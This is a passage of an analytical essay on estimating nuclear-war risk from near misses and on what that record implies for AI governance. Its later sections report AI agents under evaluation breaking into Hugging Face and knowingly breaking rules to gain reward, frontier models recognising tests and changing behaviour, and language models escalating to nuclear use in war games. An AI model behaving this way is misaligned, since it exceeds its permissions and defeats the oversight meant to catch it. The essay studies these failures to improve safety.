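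A long list of near misses looks alarming because, for any fixed q, a higher rate of incidents means a higher annual risk. But each harmless ending is also evidence that q is low. Someone who initially thought q was equally likely to be 1% or 20% should favour 1% by 16 to 1 after thirteen harmless endings.

These two effects nearly cancel out. Suppose a person starts by treating every value of q from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n incidents without nuclear use, a rule that goes back to Laplace gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one will end in nuclear use. For thirteen incidents, that chance is 1 in 15, and the annual risk is about 1.7%. Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 incidents since 1945, including the Second World War. The other 59 give a rate of about 0.8 a year, a chance of 1 in 61 for the next incident, and an annual risk of 1.3%. This list is more than four times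 as long, but the estimated risk is slightly lower. Counting incidents therefore adds almost nothing to the fact that decades have passed without nuclear use. The details of near misses are informative when they show how many more things would have had to go wrong.

The incidents were not independent either. Four of the thirteen occurred during the Cuban missile crisis or its immediate aftermath, when the same leaders commanded the same forces. If Kennedy and Khrushchev were determined to avoid war, that lowered q in all four cases, while exhausted and frightened officers would have raised it. At a q of 10%, four independent incidents would all end harmlessly 66% of the time. If all four would have ended the same way, they amount to one test, with a 90% chance of ending harmlessly. Counting them as one test raises the chance that all thirteen incidents end harmlessly from 25% to 35%.

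The number of incidents in the crisis also depends partly on what one chooses to count. Baum and colleagues include the night of 25 October, when a bear set off an intruder alarm in Duluth, Minnesota. The wrong klaxon sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

One way to use the details is to divide the path to war into steps and estimate each separately. The engineer Martin Hellman did this in 2008 for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied four numbers: the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, the chance that any given event does, the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war.

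As Baum and colleagues recount, Hellman took the first two numbers from history, 0.06 a year and one in three. The last two have no historical record, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives an annual risk between about 0.02% and 0.5%, and the whole 25-fold spread comes from the last two. Baum and colleagues add that he should have used ranges for the historical numbers too. He had only three possible starting events, and with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

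In 2013 Barrett led similar work on false alarms, where the steps are the American conference calls that bring in increasingly senior people. In such a model, closeness means how few steps were left. The alarm of 3 June 1980, for example, stopped one call short of the president. Someone still has to estimate the chance of passing each remaining step.

The 2018 model covers all fourteen routes to nuclear war that Baum and colleagues could identify. Six begin with a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack but is in a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis, any of which can escalate deliberately or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons, and it fires in what it thinks is retaliation. It may have been misled by a real explosion, whether an accident at home or abroad, an unauthorised detonation or a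 terrorist bomb. It may also have been misled by a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a civilian event such as the Norwegian rocket, an operator's error or faulty equipment.

Deterrence should work best against the three routes that involve deliberate escalation. The other eleven all involve some kind of mistake. How much of the danger comes from mistakes depends on how likely each route is, so the three deliberate routes could still account for most of it.

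Baum and colleagues give no probability of nuclear war. To calculate one from their list of incidents, they would need to know how close each came to nuclear war, and they cite Lewis and Tertrais as evidence that experts disagree about this. Any figure would involve "considerable guesswork". They also reject the simplest method, dividing one nuclear war by 72 years, because in 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate, and those conditions will not return.

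The entries in "Too Close for Comfort" also differ far too much to share one q. They include B-59, a ranch in Australia that the sect Aum Shinrikyo bought in the hope of mining uranium, and the Islamic State's search for "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. The paper also mentions an international database with at least 714 cases of theft or loss. Adding those would make the list more than ten times as long without making the world any more dangerous.

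Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, reports that Nate Silver puts the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at around 0.35% a year. Katzenstein reasons that if such a war killed a billion people, this would mean about five million extra deaths a year over 200 years, and at least one war. The arithmetic is somewhat off, since a 0.35% annual chance gives an expected toll of 3.5 million deaths a year and about a 50% chance of at least one war in 200 years. Katzenstein does not rely on the figure. He calls the odds "incalculable" and argues that scholars of nuclear strategy have treated deep uncertainty as if it were measurable risk.

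Scouras finds the models more useful. Building them requires experts to spell out the paths to war and find out where they disagree, even without reliable numbers. An honest estimate that spanned a huge range would still undermine the belief that the risk is known to be low. He is more sceptical of calculations that compound a fixed annual risk until catastrophe becomes nearly certain, because the world changes too quickly to assume that the risk will not fall.

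### What the record leaves out

Lists of near misses are also subject to selection effects, which are distortions that arise because people can observe only some incidents or some histories. The most obvious cause is secrecy. Governments withhold their assessments of nuclear risk, partly to protect secrets and perhaps partly to avoid embarrassment, whereas airlines restore public confidence by analysing accidents openly. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be a small part of a much larger number. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* says its examples are only a fraction of the false alarms reported on the American side.

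Secrecy distorts the count of incidents more than the record of how they ended, because a government can hide a false alarm but could hardly hide a nuclear attack. The hidden incidents therefore also ended without one, and discovering a thousand of them would raise the estimated rate of incidents but lower the estimate of q. The estimate of annual risk would change much more if the archives held one case that came far closer to nuclear use than any known case.

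States also differ in how much they disclose. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of the American incidents, because the United States is fairly open and well studied. Lewis and colleagues found no reported near use in China and very little information about North Korea, and they warn against treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety. They also credit Britain and the United States for their openness. A count of incidents by country therefore depends as much on what each state has disclosed as on how it has behaved. Counts by decade have the same weakness. None of the thirteen incidents began after 2001, which could mean that practice has improved or that later records are still secret.

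Hindsight affects how people label these incidents, because everyone who compiles a list knows that no nuclear war followed and has to imagine how easily one might have. Baum and colleagues decline to rate closeness, yet they judge it when they write that the 1995 rocket incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons".

People's existing opinions also affect how they interpret near misses. In experiments reported in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the fact that the breakdown had happened at all, so the same account could increase their disagreement.

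Both readings are partly right, because a false alarm that officers catch is evidence about both the rate of alarms and q. It is a mistake to consider only one of these. After the 1979 NORAD alarm, a State Department official wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A defender of the system could have cited the same frequency as proof that its officers had plenty of practice.

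### Only survivors can look back

A stranger selection effect is that people can't find, in their own past, a catastrophe that would have prevented their existence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of 100-kilometre asteroids. However common they are, no geologist will ever find a crater left by one in the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented humans from being alive today.

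In the simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues, P is the probability that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. Given that people exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. They call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so on their view the absence of a past catastrophe offers no reassurance about an event that nobody could survive.

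Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He considers the shadow "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks", because what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they actually have. The result depends largely on whether a person's own survival counts as part of that evidence. Suppose P is 50% in a dangerous world and 5% in a safer one, and Q is 10% in both. If people take their survival for granted, their chance of seeing a clean record is 91% in the dangerous world and 99% in the safer one, so the record hardly helps them tell which world they live in. But they might not have survived, and the chance of both surviving and seeing a clean record is 50% in the dangerous world and 95% in the safer one. When survival counts as evidence, the record favours the safer world by almost two to one, exactly as it would if nobody's life had depended on the outcome.

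*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It compares a world with a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction to one with a 90% chance. Someone who initially considers them equally likely, then learns that the Cold War is over, should give the more dangerous world a probability of only 1.1%. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably acceptable, though its author admits to a high chance of having missed something.

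Ordinary updating also has limits, because a short safe record cannot outweigh strong prior reasons to expect danger. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and declares the hobby safe after a few months without an accident. For nuclear war, Dynomight argues that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower the estimated annual risk.

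The anthropic shadow would be weak in the nuclear case even if Ćirković and colleagues were right about the principle. They wrote mainly about natural hazards and thought deep history was a poor guide to man-made ones. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors. *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that if near misses often turned into war, there should be many possible histories in which bombs destroyed much of the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere lived on. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a limited war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. That would be an unprecedented horror, but most of humanity would survive. If Q is 90% instead of 10%, the overconfidence ratio falls from 5.5 to about 1.06. Baum and colleagues count the missing observers as a reason to put the risk above its historical frequency, but the correction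 is small when Q is that high.

The years without nuclear use are strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 5%, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. At a constant risk of 5% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without nuclear use would have been under 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% a year 92%.

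## How writers on AI use the nuclear record

Writers on AI rarely try to calculate a probability from the nuclear record. Some cite Petrov to argue that people must keep control of any nuclear launch. Others reason that governments which barely managed nuclear weapons may fail to manage advanced AI. OpenAI has begun to describe one of its own failures in the language of near misses. Much of this draws on the same history as *Too Close for Comfort*, but that does not show that the report influenced these writers. The clearest debt is within Chatham House, where Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) say that *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* builds on the 2014 report.

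### Petrov and the human in the loop

A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to make or approve a decision that a machine could otherwise make. With a human "on the loop", a person can stop the machine but does not have to approve what it does.

Petrov's false alarm is the natural example for the stricter rule. The World Economic Forum (2018) retold it in an article about a paper on AI and nuclear risk by RAND, an American research organisation. In this version, technicians told Petrov over an intercom that they could not find the missiles on their radar screens or telescopes. But a human presence may not be enough. One of the paper's authors warns in the article that AI might convince leaders they will lose if they hesitate, which would make war more likely "even though the humans are still quote-unquote in control".

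Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and India's statement of February 2026 also refers only to decisions. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether a warning was real, and a state could honour either pledge and still give that job to a machine. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That seems to cover early warning, although SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of what "human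 control" or "human in the loop" means.

Waslekar (2025) makes a similar complaint in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*. The five largest nuclear powers say they do not use AI to command launches, which Waslekar calls "true but misleading" because they do use it to detect threats and select targets.

A person in the loop also needs independent evidence to check the machine against. Petrov had his technicians, and the officers at NORAD in 1980 had the sensors behind the faulty display. If AI merges all the sensor data into one picture before anybody sees it, an officer may have none. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, that such merging "may create false confidence". Kimball also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people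 under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and wants states to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority.

Human judgment also fails when computers play no part. Unal and colleagues point out that in a crisis the brain takes shortcuts and acts on impulse, so decisions often rest on gut feeling. Lewis and colleagues had praised such intuition when it was combined with prudence. In discussing errors in nuclear forces, Chatham House credits Petrov but also describes crews dulled by routine, officers who follow procedure without question, and excessive faith in warning systems. It cites an aviation finding that most pilot accidents in simulators happen between three and five in the morning, which is about when Odom's telephone calls came.

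Petrov's case is weak evidence for human judgment because no missile attack has ever been under way when a warning came in. Everyone who doubted a warning was therefore right, and a machine that dismissed every warning would have the same perfect record. The history is good evidence for waiting, but it does not show that people are better than machines at telling a real attack from a false one. Brzezinski was also a human in the loop, and by Gates's account he believed the warning and wanted to hit back.

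In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates acknowledge that both AI and human beings are fallible. They ask for more time to judge whether information is reliable, and for a rule that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force. This is a better lesson from the record than only requiring a human in the loop, and it fits the case of B-59.

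### The case for taking people out

Some states may have a reason to automate nuclear launch decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable. Carrying out such a threat against another nuclear power would be irrational, so a rival may expect the leader to back down. If a machine will launch when the rival crosses a line, the rival can no longer expect that. By this logic, an officer like Petrov weakens the threat, because an enemy could count on him to hesitate.

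Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which the Russian threat varied at random. They found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence, though inconsistent, that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that left the launch to people. The public samples, but not the members of parliament, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. Their experiments measure reactions to a written scenario, and a cabinet under threat may act differently. But the results identify an incentive to automate that a pledge of human control has to overcome.

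### Language models as leaders

Two studies from 2026 look at how language models make decisions about nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Payne's reference list does not include *Too Close for Comfort*.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one. Only the side that took the action knew that the escalation was unintended.

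In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one model crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning use on or near a battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went past nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The 95% figure counts every action at or above the rung for tactical use, including a few higher rungs that are threats of a strategic attack rather than nuclear use. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower rung in the other two cases. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

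GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne infers that a model that looks restrained under some conditions may be dangerous under others.

The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. A player who backed down therefore lost territory. Real leaders can gain by backing down, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did when they avoided a war.

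In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and ran every version of each five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a named state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its responses, and a nuclear threat in between 8% and 22%, depending on the model.

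The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The scoring, the deadlines and the opponent's own escalation could account for much of the remaining difference. The studies also had only one model in common, GPT-5.2.

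Jensen and colleagues found that the models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. All five runs agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know how much of the answer was chance. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was also higher when the model advised North Korea (31%) than when it advised the United States (10%), though some of that difference may be reasonable because states have different doctrines.

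These studies are much better evidence of the advice that particular models might give than of how real command works. Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison, or put a model inside an organisation where an officer can refuse an order or ring a radar station. Petrov had to decide whether an attack was real, but Payne's models never did, because the game showed them what the opponent had done, even if it hid whether the act was deliberate.

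### Whether leaders would delegate a launch

Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that such simulations start from a situation that will not arise. He argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgment. He adds that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so, and that in China one man holds the authority to launch. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The article, written for AI Frontiers, mentions neither Petrov nor *Too Close for Comfort*.

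The Soviet Union is an awkward case for Singer. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat this as a precedent for automated launch that might appeal to a weaker state losing ground. The Soviet designers still left the last step to a person, which is partly in Singer's favour, but that person would have known little beyond what the system reported.

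Singer thinks AI makes nuclear war more likely through the people who use it or fear it. Governments that expect the winner of an AI race to take everything feel less secure the more they spend. AI can deceive leaders with faked images or mislead them about how strong they and their rivals are. It also helps steer hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, leaving a human in the loop but with almost no time to think.

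This brings Singer close to the critics he is answering. He and Kimball both worry about what information reaches the leader and how fast. They differ over pledges of human control, which Singer regards as symbolic and Kimball as a necessary start. Singer is probably right that a president will not hand over the launch decision. The pledges could still help if they covered warning systems, where a military might well automate a job like Petrov's without any leader feeling that they had given up control.

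### Nuclear weapons as a precedent for advanced AI

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute the fact that Cold War proxy wars never grew into a war between great powers to "successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of continuously high risk". That management relied on direct communication, hours to decide, some distance between patrons and the forces they backed, and red lines that both sides recognised. They expect AI to weaken several of these conditions, but say it could also improve crisis management.

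In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang recall the slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" over the technology. Rendall and colleagues argue that decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever, and that apparent success in making AI systems do what their designers intend could breed the same complacency.

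Pelopidas made much the same point about overconfidence in nuclear control. However, Rendall and colleagues also call the eventual failure of deterrence a "statistical near-certainty", which assumes that the annual risk will never fall close to zero. The argument from barely successful management has its own weakness, because it depends on cases in which management really did come close to failing. B-59 may be such a case, but Able Archer probably is not. A writer who lists every famous scare as a narrow escape will make institutions look worse than the evidence supports.

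The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is imperfect in several ways. Everyone can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon in war, so we know that none has since 1945. There is no agreed threshold for an AI catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether people would detect an AI system with the wrong goals before it was in control. A government could therefore wrongly believe that its record was clean.

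AI development also involves more actors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and few people in each can authorise their use. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They worry that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. On B-59 one cautious officer could block a launch because the others needed his agreement, but a cautious AI company has no such veto over its competitors.

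On the other hand, AI ought to be easier to learn about than nuclear war, because developers can test AI systems repeatedly, while nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different submarine captain. Jensen and colleagues, for example, asked the same question five times and found that the answer changed. This advantage shrinks if models recognise tests and change their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues report frontier systems sometimes do.

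The same history also supports a more hopeful reading. Tertrais found careful conduct in nearly all the episodes he examined, and leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons through decades of hostility. Perhaps states can show the same restraint with AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, so there may still be time to avoid a race.

Payne is more cautious, because survivorship bias may make the taboo against nuclear use look stronger than it is. Nuclear restraint also means leaving a weapon unused, whereas AI companies earn money from the daily use of their systems. Restraint is harder when it means giving up income and the danger is hard to picture.

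### Learning from near misses

Nuclear forces have been poor at learning publicly from their mistakes. Chatham House argues that secrecy about past accidents hinders both accountability and learning. Harsh inspections and heavy penalties can have the same effect, because staff may hide errors to protect their careers and commanders may cover up incidents. The United States has been somewhat more open. After the Minot flight of 2007, the Air Force changed its handling rules and began putting placards on nuclear weapons in storage.

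The main account of Savitsky's outburst on B-59 appeared forty years after the event. AI developers have lately disclosed some failures much faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August, and OpenAI issued its own technical report. Rendall and colleagues cite both documents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of the rewards used in training.

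California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The nuclear-armed states have no comparable duty to report. Kimball (2026) argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that their military officials should report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

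Even when an incident is reported quickly, people still have to decide what it means. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure in its own right, because the agents got into another organisation's systems. To call it a near miss as well, a writer has to name the worse outcome it nearly caused, the steps that remained and what stopped the agents from taking them. "Warning shot" is a weaker description, because it requires only that the same kind of failure could do more damage next time. Lewis and colleagues faced a similar choice with the Minot flight, which exposed serious carelessness but brought nobody close to using a nuclear weapon.

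A useful report would also distinguish incidents that a safeguard stopped from those in which the system simply went no further. If a monitor detected the agents and cut off their access, the incident is partly evidence that the monitor works, but if the agents stopped because they had reached their goal, it is little evidence of what would happen with a more ambitious one. The report would also include the number of similar runs that ended without trouble, because ten incidents in a hundred runs call for a different response than ten in a million.

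Unlike historians of B-59, developers can investigate the remaining steps by rebuilding the incident in a sealed environment, removing one safeguard at a time and counting how often the agents get further. This would give a direct estimate of something like the escalation probability, at least for that system in that setting, if the agents do not recognise the reconstruction as a test.
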